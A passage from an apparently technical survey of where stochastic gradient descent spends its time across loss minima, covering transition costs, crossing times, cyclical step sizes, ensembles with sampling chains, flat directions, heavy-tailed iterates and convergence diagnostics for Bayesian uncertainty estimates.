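μₙ(A) = E[ (1/n) Σₖ 1{θₖ in A} ], summed over k = 0, …, n − 1.

Every limit of μₙ as n grows is a stationary distribution. There may be more than one, and the results hold for all of them. The noise doesn't need a density, so minibatches from a finite data set are allowed.

SGD normally moves along −∇L. To move in another direction for long, such as uphill, it needs many minibatch gradients in a row that err the same way. Let each step last a time η, so that a short time dt contains dt/η steps. The probability that these steps produce an average velocity v is about exp(−R(θ, v) dt/η), where

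R(θ, v) = max over p of { −p · v − log E exp(p · ĝ(θ)) }.

R is zero when v = −∇L(θ) and positive for every other velocity. Adding it up along a path γ gives the action of the path,

S(γ) = ∫ R(γ(t), γ̇(t)) dt,

and the run follows γ closely with a probability of about exp(−S(γ)/η).

The points where the full gradient is zero are minima, maxima or saddle points. Azizian and colleagues treat connected points of this kind, such as the floor of a flat valley, as one group. The transition cost Qᵢⱼ is the lowest action of any path from group i to group j. A path that only runs downhill has zero action.

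Seen from a distance, the run is a Markov chain that jumps from group i to group j with a probability of about exp(−Qᵢⱼ/η). The long-run share of a state in such a chain follows from its spanning trees. A tree pointing to i gives every other group one outgoing arrow, so that the arrows lead from anywhere to i. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities on its arrows. For small η the cheapest tree dominates the sum, and the share of group i is therefore proportional to

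exp(−Eᵢ/η), where Eᵢ = min over trees pointing to i of Σ Qⱼₖ.

Eᵢ is the energy of the group. Azizian and colleagues prove four theorems for sufficiently small step sizes.

1. The run visits the neighbourhood of each group in proportion to exp(−Eᵢ/η), up to an arbitrarily small error in Eᵢ.
2. For every group of saddle points or maxima, there is a group of local minima that the run visits exponentially more often.
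3. The share of time spent away from all the groups is exponentially small.
4. The run spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near the groups with the lowest energy.

The proofs require a smooth loss that grows without bound far from the origin, and a finite number of groups, each reachable from every other at finite cost. The gradient noise must have mean zero, light tails and some variance in every direction, and the gradient must be large compared with the noise far from the origin. In a simulation on a two-dimensional function with four minima, the distribution resembled the predicted one. All four minima have the same loss, so this is a weak test of how a run divides its time between minima with different losses.

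### The case of Gaussian noise

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Then

R(θ, v) = ‖v + ∇L‖² / (2σ²), and ‖v + ∇L‖² = ‖v − ∇L‖² + 4 v · ∇L.

The product v · ∇L is the rate at which the loss rises along the path. The action of a path that climbs a total height h is therefore at least 2h/σ², and a path that follows gradient descent in reverse achieves this minimum. The energy of a group with loss f is 2f/σ², apart from a constant.

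In the running example with B = 16, σ² is 0.25, so each unit of loss climbed adds 8 to the energy. Suppose the loss is 0 at the better minimum, 0.05 at the worse one and 0.15 at the barrier between them. Climbing out of the better minimum then adds 1.2, and climbing out of the worse one adds 0.8. The lowest-energy tree pointing to the better minimum contains only the climb out of the worse one, so the better minimum has energy 0.8. Likewise, the worse minimum has energy 1.2. The difference of 0.4 is 8 times the loss gap between the minima and doesn't depend on the barrier's height. The worse minimum's share is therefore exp(−0.4/η) times the better one's, which is about 1.8% at η = 0.1 and 0.03% at η = 0.05.

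For small steps, the stationary density under this noise is approximately proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)), and the posterior density has the same form, exp(−NL). With N = 1,000, the two agree at η = 0.008, which is also the step size that gives the posterior variance near a single minimum. At this step size, the worse minimum's relative share is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². A second minimum of similar width matters to the posterior only if its average loss is within a few multiples of 1/N of the best minimum's.

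The theorems leave out the width of each region because the exponential term dominates as η goes to zero. At a finite step size, width can matter more. If the worse minimum had a quarter of the better one's curvature in ten directions, its region would be twice as wide in each of them, which would multiply its share of the run relative to the better one's by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At η = 0.1, the run would spend about 19 times as long near the worse minimum as near the better one. A network has far more than ten directions, so loss alone is a poor guide to where a practical run spends its time.

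### Why the favoured minimum need not be the deepest

Even in the limit of small steps, the global minimum of the loss may not have the lowest energy, because the energy also depends on the noise. If the losses are the same as in the example, but the noise variance is 0.5 around the better minimum and 0.25 around the worse one, the energy barrier to leaving the better minimum is now 2 × 0.15/0.5 = 0.6, while the barrier to leaving the worse one is still 0.8. The worse minimum therefore has the lower energy, and at η = 0.1 the better minimum's share of the long-run distribution is only about 14% of the worse one's.

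Azizian and colleagues analyse a noise model based on earlier experiments with deep networks, in which the variance grows in proportion to the loss. For one weight with curvature λ and noise variance σ²λL(θ), climbing from loss L₀ to L₁ costs

(2/(λσ²)) log(L₁/L₀).

Halving the curvature doubles this barrier. Depth has only a logarithmic effect. To double the barrier to climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.1, the loss at the minimum would have to fall to 0.001. Under this noise, long runs favour flat minima more strongly than deep ones. A step size that gives the right spread of iterates around one minimum can therefore still put the wrong proportion of them near each minimum.

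*Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wu, 2026) proves that, for small steps, the stationary distribution is close to a mixture of Gaussians, one for each minimum. Each Gaussian's weight is its minimum's share, and its covariance, which gives the spread, solves the earlier equation ΣJ + JΣ = (η/B)C, with J and C taken at that minimum. As η decreases, the Wasserstein distance between the stationary distribution and the mixture shrinks faster than √η, the scale of the spreads, so the mixture also gets the variances right. The theorem requires finitely many isolated critical points without flat directions. It takes the shares as given, because they depend on the whole loss surface.

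Li and Wu tested the covariances on a digit classifier with 64 trainable weights, a penalty on large weights and some added noise. At the smallest step size, the predicted variances of the network's outputs were within about 2% of the measured ones, averaged over runs. At the largest step size and a batch size of 1, the measured variances were 47% larger than predicted. All the runs involved a single minimum, so the experiment supports the Gaussian spreads but doesn't test the shares.

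### How long a crossing takes

A run must cross between minima many times before the share of iterates near each one settles, and crossings are extremely slow at small step sizes. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that the average number of steps to reach a global minimum is about exp(E/η), where E now measures how hard the obstacles on the way are to cross. The table applies the same exponential rule to the example with Gaussian noise. Its times are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the theory doesn't determine the factor in front of the exponential.

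| Step size | Share of the worse minimum, relative to the better | Steps to leave the worse minimum | Steps to leave the better minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 3,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 9 million | 26 billion |
| 0.008 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁴³ | 10⁶⁵ |

At the step size that matches the posterior, the run never leaves the minimum where it starts. Doubling the batch size halves σ², which changes the exponent as much as halving the step size does.

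The average time depends on the worst trap a run might fall into, even if the trap is not on the direct route. Azizian and colleagues demonstrate this on a two-dimensional function with three minima. Runs start near the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a trap on the other. Some runs go straight to the global minimum, but others fall into the trap, which is deeper than the starting point, and have to climb out first. These slow runs dominate the average,

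exp( 2(L_pass − L_trap) / (ησ²) ),

where L_pass is the loss at the saddle point before the global minimum. In 500 runs at each of several step sizes, the logarithm of the time grew almost linearly with 1/η. A line with the theoretical slope fitted nearly as well as the best straight line (R² of 0.97 and 0.99).

The exponential growth disappears if every local minimum is also a global one, which other researchers have proved for some networks. That makes training easier but doesn't solve the sampling problem, because the theorem covers only the time to reach any one global minimum. A run that finds one quickly may still take exponentially long to reach another.

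### Varying the step size

Large steps cross barriers easily but give the wrong spread, and small steps do the opposite. Zhang and colleagues alternate between them. Their step size follows a cosine within each cycle,

η = (η₀/2)(cos(πr) + 1),

where r is the completed fraction of the cycle and η₀ the largest step size. In the first part of the cycle, the method runs ordinary SGD to find a new region. Later it switches to SGLD or SGHMC and saves samples until the cycle ends. For one image network, they divided 200 passes through the data into four cycles and sampled only in the last 20% of each, when the step size had fallen below 10% of its peak.

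On a two-dimensional mixture of 25 Gaussians, four chains of ordinary SGLD reached 4 of the 25 peaks in 50,000 steps each, while four cyclical chains reached all 25. On CIFAR-100, the 12 samples from four cycles formed four separate clusters. The test error rose sharply on the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles, but stayed smooth between samples from an ordinary chain. The sharp rise suggests that samples from neighbouring cycles lie in separate minima but doesn't prove it, because a curved path of low loss might connect them.

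Most of the benefit came from combining networks from several regions rather than from sampling within each one. On CIFAR-100, ordinary SGD with momentum had a test error of 22.98%. Averaging one network from each cycle reduced it to 20.81%, and cyclical SGHMC reduced it to 20.50%. Four separate full-length SGHMC chains reached 19.72% but took four times as much training. Four chains of half that length had an error of 20.82%, so the cyclical method is a good choice when training compute is limited.

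The convergence proof leaves out the exploration stage, so it doesn't show that the method samples the region around each minimum in proportion to its posterior probability. In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues weighted all samples equally because their likelihoods were similar. They also changed the posterior's temperature, which rescales its log density, so they were not targeting the original posterior.

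A random step size is another way to combine long and short moves. *Effect of Random Learning Rate* (Yoshida, Nakakita and Imaizumi, 2024) proposes Poisson SGD, in which the weights travel in a straight line for a random distance and then bounce off the minibatch gradient. The distance tends to be shorter when the loss rises along the path. For a chosen constant β, the target distribution is close to exp(−βL), so β = N would make it close to the posterior. The paper's theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the gradient noise.

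Its guarantee is too weak to show that the method moves between minima, though. After K steps, the Wasserstein distance to the target is at most

4√D Kε + Wκᴷ,

where D is the number of weights, ε bounds the average length of a step, W is the diameter of the permitted region and κ is an unknown constant below 1. In the norm that the theorem uses, K steps move the weights by at most √D Kε on average, a quarter of the first term. By the triangle inequality, the bound can then never fall below 80% of the distance from the starting point to the target. The supporting experiment is a plot of one run on a two-dimensional function, in which Poisson SGD found the global minimum and SGD stopped at a local one.

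### Training several networks and sampling around each

A deep ensemble doesn't have to cross from one minimum to another, because its separately trained networks can reach different minima in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer consider parallel exploration more promising than cyclical step sizes, because a single chain moves too slowly in high dimensions. But an ensemble has only one set of weights at each minimum, so it leaves out the uncertainty around that minimum.

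Short chains can add that uncertainty. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, use the following procedure.

1. Train several networks from separate random starts.
2. Start a full-gradient microcanonical sampler at each trained network and run it for 50,000 steps to tune its settings and move away from the exact minimum.
3. Run it for another 10,000 steps and save 1,000 or 100 sets of weights.
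4. Average the predictions of all saved weights from all chains equally.

Each chain takes 120,000 gradients on the full data set, which limits the method to fairly small problems. On six small regression data sets, training and sampling together took two to five times as long as training the ensemble alone. The log predictive density improved on all six, for example from 0.390 to 0.645 on bicycle rentals.

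Their classification results show separately how much it helps to sample around one minimum and how much it helps to use several. The table gives the log predictive density, and the values for single networks and single chains are averages over the ensemble.

| Data | Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
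| Clothing images | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Clothing images | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |

With the smaller network for clothing images, using several minima gained 0.24 and sampling around a single minimum gained only 0.04. With the larger network, each method gained about 0.13 and combining them added little more. It is hard to know in advance which kind of uncertainty will matter more for a given network.

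Sommer and Rügamer report that, on a data set of aerofoil noise, an ensemble needed 35 members to match the log predictive density of one chain with 1,000 samples. The ensemble also took longer to train, even on ten processor cores. The comparison used three random seeds and a small network, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and fewer than 700 weights. Predicting with the chain takes more computation, because each prediction needs 1,000 networks instead of 35. The comparison scored predictions for held-out observations from the same data set, so it gives little evidence about inputs far from the data, where covering several minima should help most.

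The advantage appears smaller in larger networks. For an image network with 11.2 million weights, Sommer and Rügamer report a log predictive density of −0.26 for chains started from trained networks and −0.30 for a deep ensemble. For one with 22 million weights, the scores are −0.77 and −0.99, and the two methods have the same accuracy.

### How much weight each minimum gets

Starting chains from trained networks does not give each minimum its posterior weight. If the chains stay where they start, the weight of a minimum in the average is the fraction of training runs that end there. This fraction depends on the initialization, the optimiser and the shape of the loss surface far from the minimum. Under the quadratic approximation, the posterior weight is instead proportional to

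exp(−N L_j) / √det J_j,

where L_j and J_j are the loss and curvature matrix at minimum j.

Suppose the better minimum forecasts a 90% chance of rain on the day with the unusual pressure pattern, the worse one forecasts 10%, and training finds the better one in 60% of runs. A large ensemble then forecasts 58%. If the two minima have the same curvature and their average losses differ by 0.001, the posterior at N = 1,000 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, so the forecast should be 68%. If the loss gap is 0.05 instead, nearly all the weight goes to the better minimum and the forecast should be 90%.

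Reweighting the chains by this formula is risky. An error of 0.001 in the average loss changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of e, and the determinant is hard to estimate in a large network. If the model is wrong, the exponential can also put almost all the weight on one minimum because of a small difference in loss that has little to do with predictive performance. Equal weights are a reasonable default for prediction, though Sommer and Rügamer suggest that other weighting schemes could improve on them. But the spread across equally weighted chains partly reflects how training chooses between minima, so it is not the same as posterior uncertainty.

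## Checking the assumptions against real networks

The step-size rules for plain SGD assume Gaussian gradient noise with constant covariance, small steps, and a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. Maddox and colleagues tested some of these assumptions on image networks while developing SWAG. For two networks trained on CIFAR-100, they computed Mandt and colleagues' optimal step size, 2BD/(N Tr C), corrected for momentum. It was about 4, whereas people train such networks with step sizes nearer 0.1.

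Maddox and colleagues suspect that D, the number of weights, causes the problem. C is an average over N per-observation gradients, so its rank is at most N. In a network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training images, at least 99.5% of directions have no minibatch noise, but D still counts them. The derivation also fails in this case, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence it minimises is infinite at every step size if C lacks full rank. They suggest replacing D with the rank of C or an effective number of weights, which would reduce the step size in this example by a factor of at least 200.

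The assumption of constant noise fared better in their test. Tr C barely changed late in training while the step size stayed constant, but they caution that, because the trace is a sum, its individual terms could still vary.

A 164-layer network clearly failed the curvature test. At the end of training, its curvature matrix had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. In a direction with curvature −272, the quadratic model has no stationary distribution, because each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1 + 272η, where η is the step size. At η = 0.001, the distance would grow elevenfold in ten steps. In the direction of largest curvature, plain SGD is stable only if η is below 2/3,580, or about 0.0006, assuming the eigenvalues refer to the average loss. A run with a step size of 0.1 would leave the region around this point almost at once.

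### Flat directions

Where the curvature is not negative, it is often zero. For example, if we replace the weight θ in the running example with a product w₁w₂ and the data have mean 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² plus a constant, so every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits equally well. At such a pair, J has eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0, so it has no inverse, and neither J⁻¹/N nor the sandwich covariance exists. The prior also stops being negligible, because the data alone cannot limit how far the weights extend along the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

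With r = w₁w₂ − x̄, the minibatch gradient is r(w₂, w₁), which always points across the valley. Each SGD update multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². At η = 0.008 and B = 16, r² averages about 0.25, and the difference takes about 1,000 passes through the data to shrink by 63%, while the spread across the valley settles within a few passes. In a recording of 100 passes, the loss would look stationary while the weights were still moving slowly towards w₁ = w₂, and the iterates would vary least along the valley, the one direction that the data do not constrain.

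Normalisation layers can rule out a stationary distribution altogether. If multiplying the weights by a positive constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so

‖θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θₜ‖² + η²‖ĝ‖².

In a scale-invariant network, the weight norm grows at every step unless weight decay or a similar mechanism shrinks it. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) derives stationary distributions for these networks under three training protocols, but it assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

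Since J cannot describe the width of a flat valley, singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models of this kind, uses volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights close to a minimum w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. The local learning coefficient is

λ = lim log[V(aε)/V(ε)] / log a, as ε → 0, for any a between 0 and 1.

V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For the single weight in the running example, the low-loss region is an interval of length 2√(2ε), so λ = ½. With D weights and positive curvature everywhere, λ = D/2. The product w₁w₂ has two weights, but its low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½. For the loss θ⁴, which is flatter at the bottom than any quadratic, λ = ¼.

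A lower coefficient λ means that more of the weight space near a minimum w* has low loss. When the sample size N is large, the posterior probability near w* is roughly proportional to exp(−N L(w*)) N^(−λ). At N = 1,000, if two minima have equal loss and their coefficients differ by ½, the one with the lower coefficient therefore has about 32 times as much posterior probability near it. To estimate λ, one samples weights near w* with density proportional to exp(−N L/log N) and multiplies their average increase in loss over L(w*) by N/log N.

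Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how λ affects random motion along a set of minima. For example, the loss x₁²x₂⁴ is zero on both axes, with λ = ½ on the vertical axis away from the origin and λ = ¼ on the horizontal axis away from the origin. In a heuristic calculation, a point on the vertical axis is pulled towards the origin with strength 2/x₂, which grows without bound as the point approaches. The point then continues along the horizontal axis and never returns to the vertical one. The paper's general theorem describes a candidate for this limiting motion, but Larsson leaves open whether the process converges to it. The theorem also requires isotropic noise and a loss without kinks, so it does not cover the noise of plain SGD or networks with ReLU units.

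### Slow diffusion and the tempered posterior

Weights that move freely should follow Brownian motion, in which the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) trained five pre-trained ImageNet networks for ten more passes through the data. The step length stayed nearly constant, but the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that the squared distance grew faster than in Brownian motion early in training and more slowly later, when the exponent was 0.78 instead of 1.

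Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, explain the slow phase by comparing the loss surface to a porous material. Water spreads slowly through clay because few channels are open, and SGD likewise moves slowly because it is limited to a small set of low-loss weights. Their argument, which they presented at ICLR 2026, has four steps.

1. Distance from the start grows as t^(1/d_w), where d_w is 2 for Brownian motion and larger for slower motion.
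2. A relation from the physics of porous materials gives d_w = 2λ/d_s. The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the run reaches new weights: the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2).
3. Averaged over a length scale ξ, the motion has a diffusion coefficient D_ξ = ξ^(2−d_w).
4. If D_ξ is constant in a region and a steady state exists there, its density is proportional to exp(−γL/D_ξ), where γ is a friction constant.

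With γ = 1, this density is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(N D_ξ), which is a tempered posterior without the prior. The temperature varies between regions because D_ξ depends on λ and d_s. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the difference between this density and the posterior as a limit on which weights SGD can reach.

They measured the growth of distance in the networks below. For Brownian motion the exponent is ½.

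| Network | λ | Growth exponent | d_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 0.33 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 0.32 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 0.49 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 72.1 | 0.004 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-34 (images) | 73.5 | 0.004 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 159.7 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

Power laws fitted the curves closely, with R² of at least 0.98, but the largest language model's movement was practically Brownian. For the ResNets, an exponent of 0.004 means that the distance grew by only 3% between the first step and the 2,000th. Such slow growth would be strange if the distance were measured from the start of the SGD run, so the distance probably includes movement from the earlier fine-tuning with Adam.

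The theory also predicts that d_s is at most λ, and the measurements are consistent with this. But this is a weaker confirmation than it seems, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s as 2λ times the growth exponent instead of measuring it separately. With d_s calculated this way, d_s ≤ λ holds exactly when the exponent is at most ½, even if the estimates of λ are wrong.

A quadratic loss can produce slow growth too. Suppose the curvatures are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and C = J. Each direction eventually contributes the same amount to the squared distance, but takes ten times as long to do so as the previous one. The squared distance grows by a fixed amount whenever the time increases tenfold, which is much slower than in Brownian motion. This happens even though every direction follows the Gaussian theory exactly.

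To test the tempered posterior, they used SGD to train 500 small networks from different random starts on 512 points in two interlocking crescents, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did, but after tempering, the two distributions over clusters nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the scale ξ = 0.5 by fitting the theory to the SGD results, and they started SGLD from SGD's best solutions, so SGLD's cluster shares partly reflect those starting points. The test also used the end points of 500 short runs, not the stationary distribution of one long run.

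Hennick and De Baerdemacker write that a small fitted scale λ gives a high diffusion coefficient, but this holds only for ξ above 1. At ξ = 0.5, the relation reverses.

The theory also requires large batches, although the language experiments used batches of 16. It further assumes that a single number can replace the diffusion matrix. The proof shows that the error of this replacement vanishes as η/B falls, but only because the whole matrix vanishes. For the earlier pair of weights with gradient variances of 4 and ¼, lowering η/B shrinks both diffusion coefficients but leaves one 16 times the other, and this ratio determines the shape of the stationary distribution.

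Finally, training cannot reach a steady state if the distance between iterates grows without limit. In a stationary distribution with covariance Σ, the average squared distance between two iterates far apart in training levels off at 2 Tr Σ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume a bounded set of weights, and prove that in unbounded space even a small component of distance that grows linearly with time would rule out a stationary distribution. In the ICLR version, they qualified the local steady state with the words "if it exists".

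### Noise that changes with the weights

If a network fits every training example perfectly, all the per-observation gradients are zero and so is C. The iterates then stop moving at any step size, and an uncertainty estimate based on their spread would be zero. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes one exception, in which training adds fresh random errors to the labels at each step. The noise then persists, and the weights can drift along the set of perfect fits.

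Away from a perfect fit, noise tends to be strongest in the most sharply curved directions. If C is proportional to J, the Gaussian theory predicts that the iterates spread equally in all directions. Kunin and colleagues checked this by continuing to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and plotting its path along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of six. The path was about equally wide in both, whereas the posterior would have six times the variance in the flatter one. The SWAG plots described earlier did show more variance where the loss rose slowly, but Maddox and colleagues had chosen those directions by variance, not curvature. Huang and Deng warn that treating noise as proportional to curvature can be a poor approximation in practice.

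Changes in curvature between minibatches can also give the iterates heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian. Suppose a single weight has average curvature 1, but 80% of minibatches have curvature 0.5 and 20% have curvature 3. At a step size of 1, a step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.5 or by −2 and then adds ordinary noise. Most steps halve the distance, but a run of several doublings sends the weight far away. For large r, the probability of a distance above r falls roughly as r^(−κ), where κ is the positive solution of

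E |1 − ηaₜ|^κ = 1

and aₜ is the curvature of the minibatch. Here κ = 2, because 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, and the variance is infinite. The average curvature gives no warning, since it would allow any step size below 2. At η = 0.8, κ is about 4.5 and the variance is finite. Below η = 2/3 no minibatch can increase the distance by multiplication, and the heavy tails disappear.

In a training run, this would show up as occasional large jumps in the loss and a variance estimate that depends on a few iterates and keeps rising as the run gets longer.

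The published dispute mostly concerns the gradient noise. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, found heavy tails in every setting they tested. They proposed modelling the noise with an α-stable distribution, which is Gaussian at α = 2 and has infinite variance for α below 2. In the infinite-variance case, SGD would escape minima by sudden jumps instead of gradual climbs. A follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports more mixed results, with the fit depending on the data set and the layer. With 256 neurons per layer, the noise as a whole looked α-stable, but the noise in some hidden layers was far from it. The hidden layers fitted better with 512 neurons per layer.

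*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) objects that estimating α presupposes a distribution with infinite tails, whereas gradient noise is bounded. It measured tails that were mostly as light as a Gaussian's, and the noise became more Gaussian with larger batches. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four different diagnostics and consistently found light tails. It also points out that light-tailed gradient noise is compatible with heavy-tailed iterates. In the example above, the noise at any fixed weight can be bounded, and repeated multiplication produces the extreme values.

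Huang and Deng still call the question "actively debated" in 2026. For language models, they cite an explanation based on word frequencies. A rare word appears in few minibatches, so the weights specific to it usually receive no gradient and occasionally a large one. The evidence for infinite variance is weak, since the noise is bounded. For uncertainty estimates, the tails of the iterates matter more than those of the noise, and the iterates' tails are easy to check. Each weight or prediction should be checked separately, because pooling Gaussian values with different variances produces heavy tails by itself.

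### Circulating currents

A distribution can stay constant while the weights keep circulating within it, just as the water level in a stirred cup stays constant. Physicists call a stationary state without such currents an equilibrium. Adhikari and colleagues measure the circulation near a minimum with the matrix

Q = ½η(JΣ − ΣJ),

whose entries give the average area that the path sweeps out per step in each plane of two weights. Q is zero only if JΣ = ΣJ.

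For example, suppose two weights have curvatures 3 and 1, gradient variances of 4 and a gradient covariance of 2, with η = 0.008 and B = 16. The noise tends to push both weights in the same direction. The first then returns to the minimum faster than the second, so the path turns anticlockwise more often than clockwise. At the average rate, a full turn would take about 1,600 steps, while the longest autocorrelation time is about 250, so the path would look like random motion with a slight anticlockwise bias.

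The density then cannot depend on the loss alone. The points (0.02, 0.035) and (0.02, −0.035), measured from the minimum, have the same loss, but the first is about 3.6 times as likely. If the density were proportional to a power of exp(−L), Σ would be proportional to J⁻¹ and Q would be zero. But Q can be zero without Σ being proportional to J⁻¹. The earlier pair of weights with equal curvatures and unequal noise has no circulation, yet its distribution has the wrong shape.

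Momentum adds another kind of current. Kunin and colleagues plotted the position of the ResNet-18 against its velocity along individual directions and saw noisy clockwise rotations at different rates. Chaudhari and Soatto had earlier proposed that SGD in deep networks converges to closed cycles. Kunin and colleagues consider this unlikely, because with many unrelated rotation rates the path would almost never close. Currents between position and velocity are harmless in themselves, since SGHMC with exact gradients and small steps also has them and its weights follow the posterior.

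*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) proves that steady states exist even if there is no noise in some directions. The proof adds a little Gaussian noise and lets it shrink to zero. The proof doesn't require the current to vanish, but it gives no estimate of how long a run takes to reach the steady state.

### When the loss settles but the weights do not

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and the language model Transformer-XL on Wikipedia text. The training loss levelled off, which is the usual sign that training has finished, but the norm of the full gradient did not approach zero. In a run of 300 passes through the data at a step size of 0.01, training made no clear progress after about 50 passes, and the gradient stayed large. On CIFAR-10 the gradient did vanish, probably because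 the network could fit that data set almost perfectly.

A nonzero gradient is no surprise under the Gaussian theory. From the covariance equation, the mean squared norm of the full gradient is

E‖∇L‖² = η Tr(JC)/(2B),

which is 0.001 in the running example at η = 0.008 and B = 16. The surprise is how the gradient depended on the step size. The formula predicts smaller gradients at smaller step sizes, but Zhang and colleagues found larger ones, along with more noise and higher curvature. The smaller steps had apparently let training enter steeper regions, so J and C are not fixed properties of the data and the network. A step size calculated from J and C measured at one setting may then be wrong as soon as someone uses it.

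Zhang and colleagues explain the stable loss through invariant measures, a more general term for stationary distributions. Let μₙ be the average distribution of the first n iterates. Advancing each of these iterates by one training step only replaces the first iterate's distribution in the average with that of iterate n+1, so the average of any quantity between −M and M changes by at most 2M/n. If the loss stays bounded, its time average must stop changing, whether or not the gradient vanishes.

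The same argument applies to weights that drift away forever, as long as the loss stays bounded. So a stable average loss is very weak evidence that the weights have reached a stationary distribution, and the theorem doesn't establish which distribution they might be approaching.

Iterates can also keep moving without noise. Zhang and colleagues ran deterministic gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. It converged at a step size of 0.01 but kept jumping between a few points at 0.04. The spread of those points comes from the unstable step size and contains no information about the data.

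### Four checks on a training run

These checks need only recorded iterates and a few extra runs. They work best when applied to both the weights and the predictions for held-out inputs. The minibatches should be independent draws.

1. **Plot the distance travelled.** Record the squared distance from the first saved iterate and plot it against time on logarithmic axes. In a stationary run it levels off. In the running example at η = 0.008, it reaches 63% of its final value of 0.002 after two passes and 98% after eight. A curve that is still rising means that the run is too short or has no stationary distribution. The length of individual steps is no substitute. Kunin and colleagues could predict it accurately across many step sizes, batch sizes and momentum values, but weights that wandered freely under the same noise would take steps of nearly the same length.

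2. **Compare early and late covariance.** Split the recording in half and compare the means and variances. With 100 independent samples in each half, the ratio of the two variances has a standard error of about 20%, so only differences well beyond that indicate drift. A shift in the mean with stable variances suggests slow movement along a valley.

3. **Halve the step size.** The variance should fall by about half, and the autocorrelation time should double, so the second run has to be twice as long. A much larger fall suggests that the original steps were too large or the tails heavy. If the variance stays the same or rises, the run has probably moved to a region with different curvature. Shuffled data can mislead here: for small steps, the variance at the end of each pass falls by a factor of about eight.

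4. **Vary the batch size.** Doubling the batch size should also halve the variance. If it has little effect, the movement comes from something other than minibatch noise, such as an unstable step size. As Adhikari and colleagues note, multiplying the step size and the batch size by the same factor should leave the stationary distribution unchanged, provided that the steps remain small and each batch is a small part of the data.

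A run that passes all four checks behaves like a stationary process driven by minibatch noise, but the spread of its iterates may still have the wrong size or shape. Detecting this requires a comparison with known answers or with outcomes not used in training.

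## Judging the resulting uncertainty estimates

A user needs to check whether the samples follow the intended distribution and whether the predictions agree with new observations. The running example shows that passing one check does not guarantee passing the other. Suppose a sampler draws exactly from the posterior of the original model, which assumes that observations have variance 1 when their true variance is 4. The 95% interval for a new observation still extends only 1.96 to each side of the fitted mean and contains about 67% of new observations.

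If the assumed variance is corrected to 4, a sampler that always stays at the fitted weight gives intervals that contain almost exactly 95% of new observations, because uncertainty about the weight would add only 0.004 to a variance of 4. The predictions are therefore well calibrated even though the samples show no uncertainty about the weight.

### Comparing chains

Several chains that follow the same distribution should give the same results. The standard diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For long chains it is approximately

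R̂ = (W + B)/W,

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means. Some versions take the square root. A value near 1 means that the chains agree, and many users accept anything below 1.1.

R̂ can differ greatly between a network's weights and its predictions. In the earlier model tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x), suppose one chain stays near the weights (1, 3) and another near (3, 1), each with a variance of 0.01 per weight. The means of w₁ are 1 and 3, so B is 2 and R̂ is 201. Yet the two chains make the same predictions, for which R̂ is close to 1. A large R̂ for a weight may therefore reflect only the order of the hidden units.

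Agreement between predictions can mislead too. If two chains stay near the minimum that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on the day with the unusual pressure pattern, R̂ is close to 1, although neither has found the weights that forecast 10%. Sommer and Rügamer warn that diagnostics based on predictions can give good scores to chains that are uniform in this way. Chains from separately trained networks would reveal the disagreement.

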